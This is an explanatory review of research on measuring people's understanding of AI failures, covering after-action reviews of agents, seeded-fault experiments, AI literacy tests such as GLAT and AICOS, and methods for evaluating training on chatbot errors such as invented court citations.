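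The researchers also sorted the students' comments using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning abilities from least to most demanding, starting with remembering facts. All 11 students reached the fifth of its six levels, evaluating, at least once. But AAR/AI asks people whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and anyone who gives a reasoned answer is evaluating the agent. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students understood the agent better than they would have without AAR/AI.

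### Testing AAR/AI against no AAR/AI

Khanna and colleagues ran an experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They used a coin toss to assign 33 people to use AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group that worked without it. Everyone took part by video call, in sessions of about two hours.

Participants watched a game in which two AI players bought troops and sent them along two lanes to attack each other's bases. The researchers told participants in advance that one player would lose and asked them to find "problems" with it. That player chose its actions by predicting what would follow from each one. Both groups saw the same diagrams of its predictions for two decisions.

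The diagrams contained ten known faults, which Khanna and colleagues also call bugs. Five were wrong predictions about the next stage of the game. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two powerful troops called immortals, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round. The other five were wrong estimates of who would win. In one of these, the agent put its chance of winning at more than 99% if it bought one marine but only 0.1% if it bought two. The faults had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in early trials rarely found the subtle ones.

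Both groups predicted the agent's next action, watched what it did and described it. The AAR/AI group also explained why they thought the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They then answered similar questions about each problem they found in the diagram, and could label it. Each row of the diagram showed a possible action and its predicted consequences. The AAR/AI group had to finish one row before starting another, while the other group could move around the diagram freely.

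Participants earned one point for marking each fault's location and another for describing it, or half a point for a partial description. The researchers calculated recall, the share of the ten faults that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's reports that identified a fault.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | .233 | .080 |
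| Equivalent number of faults found, out of ten | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Precision | .179 | .116 |

The difference in recall was large (d = 1.12), and that in precision was medium-sized (d = 0.51, p = .046). More people in the AAR/AI group than in the other group found each of the ten faults. Judging by recall, AAR/AI participants found about three times as many faults. Khanna and colleagues say these participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

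#### What caused the improvement?

The experiment gives good evidence that people using AAR/AI find more faults, but it can't show which part of the process helped. The AAR/AI group answered extra questions, had to finish each row and could label problems. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. A simple instruction to check every row might have produced much of the benefit.

Labelling may have helped by encouraging people to look for patterns. Participants who used labels based on ideas about AI, the game or arithmetic tended to find more faults, with correlations between .45 and .54. But people who are good at finding faults may also write better labels. Researchers could separate the effects by giving one group the labels, another the extra questions and a third only the rule about finishing each row.

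People also find more faults by reporting more problems. If each person in the AAR/AI group had made 13.2 reports with the other group's precision of .116, they would have found about 1.5 faults. This rough calculation suggests that extra reports could account for about half of the rise from 0.8 to 2.3 faults.

Khanna and colleagues respond that reporting more problems indiscriminately should have lowered precision, whereas the AAR/AI group had higher precision. This is a good reply, but the evidence on precision is weaker than the evidence on recall. The 95% interval for the difference in precision runs from about 0.1 to 12.5 percentage points, and the difference was not significant when the researchers analysed the two kinds of fault separately.

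The researchers gave credit for each fault only once, so correctly reporting the same fault three times resulted in lower precision than reporting it once. A precision of .179 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the reports were mistaken. The AAR/AI group may have repeated themselves more because they had to work through each row, so their true advantage in precision could be larger than measured.

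Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Khanna and colleagues think two hours was too short for the task. They also refused to tell participants whether a suspected problem was real, because a person debugging a system would normally have nobody to tell them. This kept the researchers from giving away answers, but some participants may have been unsure what counted as a problem.

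#### Did they understand the faults?

Participants could find some faults without knowing much about how the agent reasoned. One noticed that the diagram gave a total of nine marines but showed only six, which is a useful check but requires only counting.

The scores also left out the question most relevant to understanding, which was why each problem had occurred. Participants answered it as part of AAR/AI, but they earned points only for locating and describing the problem. One of the more successful participants noticed that the agent's forecast included three extra marines for no apparent reason. When asked why, the participant wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction." Under the scoring rules, someone could give that answer and still receive full marks.

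The experiment also tested people only while they were using AAR/AI. The results therefore show that AAR/AI helps people find faults, but not that they understood the agent better after they stopped using AAR/AI.

### Using AAR/AI with ChatGPT and in Minecraft

*How Far Are We?* (Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later used AAR/AI to study a chatbot. Twenty-two software engineering students did three programming tasks. Eleven used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and the others could use any online resources except generative AI. The ChatGPT group answered AAR/AI questions before and after each task.

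Before the first task, six of the 11 students expected ChatGPT to provide all the information they needed. Afterwards, all 11 said it had provided only some of it. From the students' written answers, Choudhuri and colleagues identified five problems: limited advice on specialist topics, failure to understand the problem, incomplete help, hallucination and wrong guidance. The researchers call these faults, but most are failure modes, because they describe what ChatGPT did wrong and not why.

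The study is a useful record of what the students noticed, but it doesn't measure whether their explanations were right. For example, one student said that ChatGPT had invented answers because it lacked access to the documentation for some software packages. That is plausible, but the researchers had no answer key to score it against. They attributed the faults to breaches of Microsoft's guidelines for designing AI systems, such as the one to make clear how well a system works. A warning could have prepared students for an invented function, but the lack of one doesn't explain why ChatGPT invented it.

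People in the study's trial sessions found the AAR/AI questions burdensome and gave sparse answers, so the researchers replaced some open questions with multiple-choice ones. One of the main results was that the ChatGPT group reported much more frustration than the other group, with a median rating of 14 compared with 9. Choudhuri and colleagues link this to ChatGPT's errors, which several students complained about. But only the ChatGPT group had to answer the AAR/AI questions, so the burden of answering them could explain part of the difference.

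*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a debriefing tool for people who work with an AI agent in the video game Minecraft. A person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards, the person can replay videos from both points of view, jump to moments when the agent made decisions, and ask GPT-4 questions about them. For instance, if the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough, the person could ask what stage of its plan it had reached.

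Gu and colleagues did not test the tool on people, but they proposed an experiment in which people would build three houses with or without it. The researchers could make this a seeded-fault test by disrupting what the agent perceived, decided or did, and seeing whether people could tell why its behaviour had changed.

The tool's chatbot would also need checking. It answers from written logs and a description of the agent, and has no access to the videos. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour were clear but not always accurate. Such a debriefing could leave a person with a convincing but false explanation.

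### Teaching or measuring?

A debriefing can help people understand a failure or measure how well they already understand it, but doing both at once is hard. Suppose an assessor thinks the agent added the old customer reviews because it couldn't read the spreadsheet. A facilitator might ask, "Did it use the list of old reviews?" The assessor checks and gives the right answer. The question helped the assessor learn, but the researcher can no longer tell whether the assessor would have found the fault alone.

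Even a neutral question, such as "Why did it do that?", may lead people to look for a cause they would otherwise have ignored. A debriefing score can therefore overstate what people would notice at work, where nobody prompts them.

Group discussion also makes it harder to tell what each person understood on their own. In the Army's version, the group agrees on one account of what happened. If one person out of eight understands the failure and explains it well, all eight may give the right answer by the end. Using the debriefing as a test may also make answers more guarded, since people tend to speak more openly when they won't be judged.

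Some researchers ask similar questions without trying to measure understanding. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants read descriptions of five kinds of agent failure. Those who described a similar experience of their own said what they had wanted, what the agent had done and what had gone wrong. Participants were told there were "no right or wrong answers." This is a sensible way to collect experiences, but because participants had already read what kind of failure to look for, their answers can't show whether they would have diagnosed it themselves.

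#### Separating the two

The simplest remedy is to have everyone write down their answers alone before any discussion. Researchers can score these answers with a rubric, and the facilitator can then teach as much as they like. The facilitator should read the first questions from a script, and the researchers should record any hints. In a group, the written answers also show who understood the failure before others explained it.

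To find out what people learned from the discussion, researchers need to test them later on a new case with a similar fault in a different setting, so that people can't just repeat the answer they heard. For example, if the discussion was about an agent that added old customer reviews to a spreadsheet, the new case could be about an agent that reads a list of people who have unsubscribed and then emails them anyway.

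Suppose 40 people review the spreadsheet failure. In their written answers, 12 (30%) identify the fault, and after the discussion all 40 can state it. A week later, 22 of them (55%) diagnose the email failure without help, compared with 16 of 40 similar people (40%) who had no debriefing. The written answers measure how well people understood the failure at the start. The perfect score straight after the discussion shows mainly that people could repeat what they had just heard. The results a week later suggest that the debriefing helped some people.

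#### A 2026 study with written records

Wu and colleagues used a procedure close to the first remedy. Twenty regular users of AI agents, working alone, each reviewed two or three finished tasks. They judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task and explained their reasoning, then described how it had done the work. In some sessions, they saw only the chat, which included the request, a list of the agent's progress and its final output. In others, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps.

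| What went wrong | Correct verdicts with chat only | Correct verdicts with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The user's request mixed up two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The user's request left out a sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
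| All tasks | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

With the diagram, people also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, compared with 57% without it. The diagram helped most when it made the error visible, for example by showing two branches where there should have been three. It helped less with the fictional place, which people could detect only by questioning a detail in a job applicant's CV. QIC-WD likewise reports that after-action reviews of human performance are more effective when they use objective records such as videos.

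Two of the four failures began with the user's request, not the agent. The after-action review suits such cases well because participants start by asking what was supposed to happen. By comparing the answer with the request, they can see that the agent did what it was told, whereas someone who looks only for the agent's mistakes may invent one.

Participants gave the right verdict in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, for example by checking the request against the output, but in only five of the other 23. One participant saw three CVs and three rows in the results, assumed that the task had worked, and didn't notice the fictional place. Comparing sources probably helped, but people who already suspected an error may also have been more likely to do it.

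The verdicts have a serious weakness as a measure of understanding because every task contained an error. Anyone who always said "it failed" would have scored 100%. Including some successful tasks would have revealed false alarms. The researchers could also score participants' written or spoken reasons against the known causes, to separate those who had found the error from those who were just suspicious.

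After each review, participants completed a similar task, such as processing a new set of customer reviews. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 without it, not a significant difference. But this task didn't directly retest their ability to diagnose errors. People with the diagram edited and reran it, while the others wrote a new request, so the result also depended on how easy each method was to use. A better test of what they had learned would have had everyone review another finished task without the diagram and without being told whether it contained an error.

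## Written tests of knowledge about AI's limits

A written test can reach far more people than a debriefing. Everyone answers the same questions without a facilitator, and a computer can mark most of the answers. Researchers have developed several tests of AI knowledge and tried them on hundreds or thousands of people, but most of the questions aren't about failures.

### Writing the questions

Test writers start by stating what people should be able to do. "Understand hallucination" is too vague to test, but "pick out the requests most likely to produce invented citations" is specific enough. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) planned a test of university students' knowledge of generative AI by drawing 25 concepts from 19 research papers, reports and company publications. They then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions to cover them.

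Questions should also vary in depth. A common guide is Bloom's taxonomy, whose revised form has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Three questions about the invented court cases show the difference.

A fact question can be answered from memory:

> Which statement is true of a chatbot that has no access to a legal database?
>
> a) It cites a case only if it has read the whole decision.
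> b) It can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.
> c) It invents cases only when the user asks for fiction.
> d) It warns the user whenever it has invented a case.

The answer is b. A prediction question makes people apply that knowledge:

> Which request to this chatbot is most likely to produce an invented case?
>
> a) Summarise the court decision pasted below.
> b) Name the court that decided *Brown v. Board of Education*.
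> c) List five decisions on whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing.
> d) Correct the spelling in this brief.

The answer is c. An explanation question requires some analysis, and people answer it in their own words:

> Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases was real, and it said yes. Why was this poor evidence?

An answer could earn one point for saying that ChatGPT didn't look the case up, and another for adding that ChatGPT produced the reassurance the same way it produced the case, so the same fault could affect both.

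The level of a question depends partly on what people have already been taught. A lawyer whose training course used the airline example could answer the prediction question from memory, so testers need fresh examples. They can also use practical exercises. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (Liu and Levy, 2026) suggests asking students who tend to accept AI output without checking it to identify invented citations.

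### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Someone could choose the right answer to the prediction question for a bad reason. A two-tier question checks for this by asking for the reason as well:

> Why is that request the riskiest?
>
> a) Few such decisions exist, so a plausible citation will probably not match a real one.
> b) The chatbot's database of court decisions is out of date.
> c) Airlines have had most of these decisions removed from the internet.
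> d) The chatbot wants to mislead the lawyer.

People earn the mark only if they get both parts right, which cuts the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to about 6%. Wrong reasons also help identify misconceptions. For example, someone who chooses b has predicted the failure correctly but shares Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT is a kind of search engine.

A simpler way to deal with guessing is to subtract marks for wrong answers. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) used a corrected score for GLAT, whose questions have four options each. The usual formula is:

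corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

A person who guesses on all 20 questions will get about five right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of zero. The formula treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, but many people choose a wrong answer because they believe it.

Concept inventories are multiple-choice tests designed to find out what people believe, with common misconceptions as the wrong options. *Construction and Preliminary Validation of a Dynamic Programming Concept Inventory* (2024) names the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test from 1992, as one of the first and most widely used. To write one about AI systems inventing court cases, researchers could ask people to explain the failure in their own words, then use the most common mistakes as the wrong options. Without those answers, experts may write options that nobody believes.

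At least two concept inventories for AI exist. Zhang, Perry and Lee found the one in *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory* valid and reliable for middle school students. Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) present one for adults and other non-experts in *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*. They collected misconceptions from earlier research, experts and their own data, then tried the questions on experts and non-experts and revised them, mainly to make them clear and suitable for different settings. They call the result a first draft. Both inventories cover AI in general, so neither replaces an inventory written specifically about failures.

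### Finding the weak questions

Before using a test, researchers try it on a pilot group and calculate two figures for each question. Difficulty is the share of people who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination is how well the question separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly. One simple way to calculate it is to subtract the share of correct answers in the lower-scoring half from the share in the higher-scoring half.

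Suppose 100 people take a pilot test about the invented cases.

| Question | Correct in the top 50 | Correct in the bottom 50 | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can chatbots invent sources? | 49 | 47 | .96 | .04 |
| Which request is riskiest? | 40 | 20 | .60 | .40 |
| A badly worded question | 12 | 14 | .26 | −.04 |

The question about the riskiest request is the most useful for ranking people. The badly worded question should be dropped, because weaker candidates did slightly better on it than stronger ones. The easy question is nearly useless for ranking people, but a law firm that wants to confirm that all its staff know chatbots can invent sources should ask it.

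Jin and colleagues piloted their 25 questions on 200 students and dropped five with a discrimination below .3. Two of the five concerned AI's limits. One was about why developers try to align AI systems with human values, and the other was about what happens when a text is too long for a model to process at once. Such questions can discriminate poorly because they are badly written or because hardly anyone knows the subject. If hardly anyone knows the subject, dropping the question makes the test more consistent but narrower.

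Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gave more weight to content when choosing questions. They gathered 282 questions, mostly from earlier tests and online courses. After removing duplicates and unclear wording and adding a few questions of their own, they had 107. They had 514 German-speaking adults answer all 107, then kept 51 for their test, AICOS. They included six that didn't meet their statistical criteria because these covered important points that no other question did.

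#### Item response theory

Difficulty and discrimination depend on who takes the pilot test. A question that looks easy among computer science students may look hard among retired teachers. Item response theory deals with this by estimating people's ability and the properties of the questions on a common scale. In one widely used version:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

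Here θ is the person's ability (0 is average), b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0.5. On a question with a discrimination of 1.5, someone with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of being right, and someone with an ability of −0.5 has an 18% chance. On a question with a discrimination of 0.4, their chances are 60% and 40%, so researchers learn much less from the answer about which person knows more. AICOS used a version of this model that also allows for guessing, which stops the chance of a right answer from falling to zero on a multiple-choice question.

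The theory also shows which people a test measures best. GLAT is most precise for students somewhat below average and less precise for strong ones, so it would be a poor way to compare experts.

### Recognising an answer and explaining it

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined fact, prediction and explanation questions in one test. The researchers had built a dashboard that shows whether a system for suggesting job vacancies treats groups fairly. They used artificial data in which they had planted disadvantages for some groups, including women and people aged 54 or over. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers took the same test before and after using the dashboard.

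Fact questions carried 16% of the marks, prediction questions 36% and explanation questions 48%. One prediction question asked what would happen to the overall fairness score if one of the four measures behind it got worse. An explanation question asked what the overall score meant and how the dashboard calculated it.

Two questions covered the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a group receives suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Participants first chose the meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list, then explained the measure in their own words. Their results before using the dashboard were as follows.

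| | Full marks for explaining | Half marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right meaning (40 people) | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Chose a wrong one or "I don't know" (30 people) | 11 | 2 | 17 |

Of the 40 people who chose the right meaning of "impact ratio" on the multiple-choice question, 16 got no marks for explaining it, even though they could still see the options. Some had probably guessed. Four people wrote that they didn't know what the impact ratio was, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" on the multiple-choice question.

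The 11 people who chose wrongly but explained well are harder to account for. The marking may have been generous, because people could apparently earn full marks by saying that the measure compares groups with the most favoured one. The multiple-choice question also required them to interpret a number, and the ratio is easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues suggest at one point that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition a low one does.

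The median overall test score was low, at 40% before participants used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Yet 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen, such as age. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic instead of the group. Time spent on the task predicted who would name the group correctly, but test scores didn't. The dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups prominently, so people could find them without understanding the measures.

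### Testing whether people understand a warning

Comprehension tests can also measure how well a text informs its readers. In the United States, makers of non-prescription medicines use label comprehension studies to check whether ordinary people understand a proposed label. Participants keep the label in front of them while they answer, so the study tests the wording rather than their memory. Many questions describe an imaginary person and ask whether that person can safely take the medicine. The researchers set comprehension targets for the most important messages in advance, and include people who read poorly.

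A written test could check whether people understand a notice saying that a chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Almost anyone could repeat the notice, so it would be better to ask about a situation: "A lawyer asks the chatbot for five court cases, then asks it whether they are real. Has she followed the advice?" If many people answered yes, the notice would need to say that checking means using a different source. Correct answers would show that people understood the notice, but not that they would follow it.

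The dashboard study made a similar comparison for a system's documentation. Twenty-eight participants named the page explaining the fairness measures as one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard. They scored 45.0% on average, compared with 45.3% for everyone else. The page may still have helped them, since the people who valued it may have been those who needed the most help, but their praise was not a sign that they had understood it.

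### How much do AI literacy tests cover failures?

Several tests of general AI knowledge are now available.

| Test | Questions | People in the main study | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 | 355 university students | Generative AI: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | AI in general, with nine questions on generative AI |
| AICOS short form | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | A selection from AICOS |
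| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' scale | 26 | 800 adults in Israel | AI systems, their users and their effects on society |

Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a test's questions rank people, was .80 for GLAT and .83 for AICOS. Verí reports .71 for the short form. Researchers usually accept .7 or more. The short form is less consistent mainly because it has fewer questions, but the full AICOS takes about 22 minutes, which is too long for many surveys. Even a very consistent test can lack questions about some of AI's failures.

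#### Counting the questions

By a fairly generous count, six of GLAT's 20 questions concern failures. They cover outdated answers from a customer service chatbot, the reliability of a chatbot's facts, its knowledge of current market trends, its summary of a research paper, biased hiring, and leaks of private information. None mentions invented sources. A student who got all six wrong and everything else right would score 70%, slightly above the pilot group's average of 67% on the same 20 questions.

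The pilot results also show why separate scores are useful. Many students seem to have known that they should check a chatbot's output without knowing the reason. About 70% knew to check its facts against other sources, and 72% knew to compare its summary of a paper with the original. But only 27% knew that a large language model generates text by predicting the next word, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. One of the wrong options was that it analyses and summarises web content, which is close to Schwartz's "super search engine".

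AICOS has a similar balance. Four of the first 29 questions in *Items in the AICOS Long Version* concern failures. These 29 include the questions on applying, creating and detecting AI and some of the ethics questions, but not the nine on generative AI, so the share for the whole test may be different. Seven of the 29 are also in the short form, and only one of those seven, about discrimination in predictive policing, concerns failures.

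Two of the four questions have doubtful answer keys. One describes a system that identifies dogs almost perfectly in its training pictures but fails on a new picture of a German shepherd. According to the key, the system may be overfitting, meaning it has learned its training examples too closely, so nobody should add more data. But adding more varied data is a standard remedy for overfitting, so someone who understands overfitting well could be marked wrong.

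The other question describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and began posting racist messages within days. The answer marked correct is that its training data was biased, while "unexpected, problematic user interactions" is marked wrong. Since Tay was learning from its users, the two answers describe much the same cause. Both questions passed the statistical checks, which show whether stronger candidates tend to choose the answer marked correct, but not whether that answer is right.

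Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Different Types and Domains of AI Knowledge*, separately score "epistemic knowledge", which concerns the features of AI outputs and how systems construct them. Their scale also covers what AI is and how it works. Epistemic knowledge would include knowing that a chatbot can write a citation without looking it up. Verí reports that people with more of this knowledge tended to trust generative AI less. That is encouraging if they trusted it less because they had learned about its faults, but people who already distrusted AI may also have been more willing to believe bad things about it.

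#### Questions that go out of date

The intended answer to the GLAT question about market trends is that a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest trends accurately, because its knowledge stops at a cutoff date. That was reasonable for many chatbots in 2024, but it is wrong for one that can search the web. Another GLAT question is about how retrieval gives a model up-to-date information, so a well-informed student might now hesitate over the market question.

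An AICOS question presents making an ironic remark as a good way to tell whether an online assistant is a person or an AI system. This method too has become much less reliable. Test writers can keep such questions accurate for longer by describing the system, for example as "a chatbot that cannot search the web", but they should still review the answer key whenever the technology changes.

### Do written tests only reward vocabulary?

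A critic could say that these tests mostly measure vocabulary. At least six GLAT questions depend on knowing terms such as "token" and "zero-shot learning", which is as many as are about failures. A student could memorise both terms without learning to check anything, and a careful lawyer who had never heard of them could still check every citation.

The best evidence against this objection comes from an experiment with 83 students from medical and nursing backgrounds. They took GLAT, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and took a chart-reading test. They then interpreted charts about nurses' teamwork in a simulated hospital ward, first alone and then with new data and a chatbot's help. Jin and colleagues examined which scores predicted how well the students did with the chatbot, controlling for the other scores and for how well they had done alone.

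Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot (p = .040). Students' ratings of their own skill had a slight negative relationship with performance (−0.16), which was not significant. GLAT therefore seems to measure something more useful than self-ratings do, and vocabulary alone seems unlikely to have helped students read charts.

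The result is still uncertain. The 95% interval for the GLAT effect runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, and chart-reading skill was a stronger predictor, at 0.32. General reading or reasoning ability might also have improved both the GLAT scores and the answers about the charts. Above all, the task was to get good help from a chatbot that Jin and colleagues had designed to make fewer mistakes. It didn't measure whether students with higher GLAT scores were better at catching the mistakes that remained.

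AICOS has weaker evidence on this point. Its scores correlated at .42 with a short follow-up quiz, but that quiz also tested technical knowledge, so people who knew the vocabulary would have had an advantage on both tests.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Framing, Judging, Steering*, argue that knowledge of AI reveals little about how well someone works with it. They propose a platform that presents people with flawed answers and separately scores how well they define a task, judge the AI system's output and correct it. They have tried it only on simulated learners, so it isn't yet an alternative to the written tests. They also cite an analysis of 16,851 exchanges between university students and ChatGPT, in which students explicitly checked its output only about 4% of the time. Some may have checked elsewhere, which a chat log wouldn't show. Still, the low figure suggests that many students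 who would choose "check other sources" on a test don't do it when they are working.

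## Measuring whether teaching about AI failures worked

People taught about AI failures may learn what to check but never check it, or become so suspicious that they reject good answers along with bad ones. Researchers need different measures to detect these outcomes, and a comparison group to show that the lesson caused any change they find.

### Four levels of evaluation

In the 1950s the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick proposed evaluating courses at four levels. Reaction is what people thought of the course, and learning is what they know or can do at the end. Behaviour is what they do differently at work, and results are the effects on the organisation. Arthur and colleagues (2003) described this scheme as still the most popular in their meta-analysis of workplace training.

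Suppose a law firm gives 100 lawyers and assistants a two-hour course on chatbot errors.

| Level | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did staff find the course useful? | Ratings from 1 to 5 at the end of the session |
| Learning | Can they tell sound chatbot work from unsound? | A test before and after the course, using briefs that contain real, invented and misdescribed cases |
| Behaviour | Do they check citations at work? | The share of cited cases that staff opened in the firm's research service before filing |
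| Results | Do fewer errors leave the firm? | The number of invented or misdescribed cases that anyone finds in its filings |

The firm cares most about the last measure, but it is the hardest to interpret. If courts found two bad filings in the year before the course and none in the year after, chance or a better chatbot could easily explain the difference.

A single score can also hide differences between kinds of learning. *Application of Cognitive, Skill-Based, and Affective Theories of Learning Outcomes* (Kraiger, Ford and Salas, 1993) divides learning into cognitive, skill-based and affective outcomes, or roughly knowledge, skill and attitude. At the law firm, knowledge would include why a chatbot can misquote a real case, skill would include finding the false quotation in a long brief, and attitude would include being willing to delay a filing to look for it. The firm could measure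 these with a written test, a timed exercise and a questionnaire, respectively.

#### Does one level lead to the next?

Success at one level of Kirkpatrick's scheme doesn't guarantee success at the next. The main criticism of the scheme is that people assume it does, expecting a course they like to teach them something and what they learn to change how they work. In *Measuring knowledge organization as a method for assessing learning during training*, students on a programming course judged how closely pairs of concepts were related, and researchers compared their judgements with an expert's. The students' scores rose after the course but did not predict how well they did on a take-home exam 12 weeks later. The Delaware lawyer who corrected only the quotation marks in his brief had already taken several courses in AI ethics.

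Even when two levels improve together, the first may not have caused the second. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They pick the likely next word, imitate example answers, and choose between two answers according to a scoring system. The tutorial also shows how a model can produce biased or manipulative text.

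The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. In the same session, everyone then rated their own AI literacy and talked to a chatbot. The chatbot tried to persuade them to donate to charity, to give money without a specific cause, or to choose a particular hotel, but no real money changed hands.

People who took the tutorial rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, although the 95% interval for that reduction runs from 4% to 65%. But people who rated their literacy higher were no less likely to be persuaded, and a statistical analysis found no evidence that the ratings explained the tutorial's effect.

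Knowledge may still have made a difference, because Fan and colleagues measured literacy by self-report, which can be closer to measuring a reaction than measuring learning. People might have learned something useful about persuasion that the questionnaire missed. A performance test before the conversation would have given a better idea of whether learning led to the change in behaviour.

Kirkpatrick's scheme is easier to defend as a checklist than as a theory of how training works, because a checklist is useful even if the levels don't cause one another. Arthur and colleagues use it to ask, "Effective in terms of what?" A firm that wants to avoid sanctions should look at behaviour, while a firm that wants staff to know its new policy can reasonably stop at a written test. Separating the levels also makes it harder to present high ratings from staff as evidence that the firm's briefs are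 now safer.

### Gains and control groups

Researchers often give the same test before and after a course. The number of points that people gain depends partly on where they started, because someone who begins with 90 out of 100 can't gain 30 points. Normalised gain adjusts for this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

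Suppose half of the law firm's staff take the course and the other half take only the two tests.

| | Before | After | Points gained | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 40 | 70 | 30 | 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 |
| Untaught | 40 | 52 | 12 | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2 |

The untaught group gained 12 points, probably because people remembered the questions or looked up the answers after the first test. If the same thing happened in the taught group, 12 of its 30 points, or 40% of its improvement, came from retaking the test. Without the untaught group, the firm might have credited the course with all 30. The experiment by Stringham and colleagues had no untaught group, so its results are open to the same doubt.

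Normalised gain can mislead when people start with high scores. Someone who goes from 90 to 95 has the same gain of 0.5 as someone who goes from 40 to 70, although the first person may have answered only one more question correctly. Someone who drops from 90 to 80 has a gain of −1. Researchers should therefore also report the scores from before and after the teaching.

#### A course built around AI's mistakes

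*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* describes a university course on database design in which students looked for errors in AI-generated work. In some of the weekly AI exercises, students examined faulty output, such as a database diagram that broke the rules linking one table to another, and worked out what was wrong. They also designed databases for an imaginary Santa's workshop, correcting the AI system's suggestions.

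The course's 13 students answered seven multiple-choice questions at the start, and the same or nearly the same questions in their midterm and final exams. Their average score rose from 4.25 to 6.83 out of 7. They gained 2.58 of the 2.75 marks they could have gained, which is a normalised gain of 0.94.

The students clearly knew more at the end, but the reason is much less clear. They had also watched videos, done the reading and completed homework, which would probably have taught them something about databases anyway. They had already seen the questions, and the first test didn't count towards their grades while the exams did. The paper acknowledges that the course had no control group. A fair comparison would have been with students who took the same course but corrected errors made by people.

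The questions were also about databases, not AI. Students answered five questions about AI at the start, such as what a "token" is, but the paper reports no later results for those questions. The study is therefore some evidence that AI's mistakes can help teach another subject, but it can't show that the students got better at understanding or predicting AI's failures.

#### The right comparison

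An experiment can have a control group and still not measure the effect of teaching. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the patients. Those doctors scored 73% and the others 85%, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups had been trained in AI, the difference measures the effect of the errors rather than the training.

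All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead them, but untrained doctors might have done much worse or just as badly. An earlier trial has the same limitation, because all 58 doctors in it had also been through the training. LUMS, the Pakistani university where some of the researchers work, reports that doctors in that trial scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with ordinary online resources. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to train only some of the doctors and then show all of them the same mixture of good and bad advice.

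### Retention and transfer

A test at the end of a lesson shows what people can remember for a few minutes. A retention test repeats the measurement weeks or months later. Suppose the law firm's taught group scores 70 straight after the course and 60 three months later, while the untaught group scores 52 both times. The course's advantage has fallen from 18 points to 8. The firm needs to retest the untaught group too, because its members may have learned about chatbot errors from the news in the meantime.

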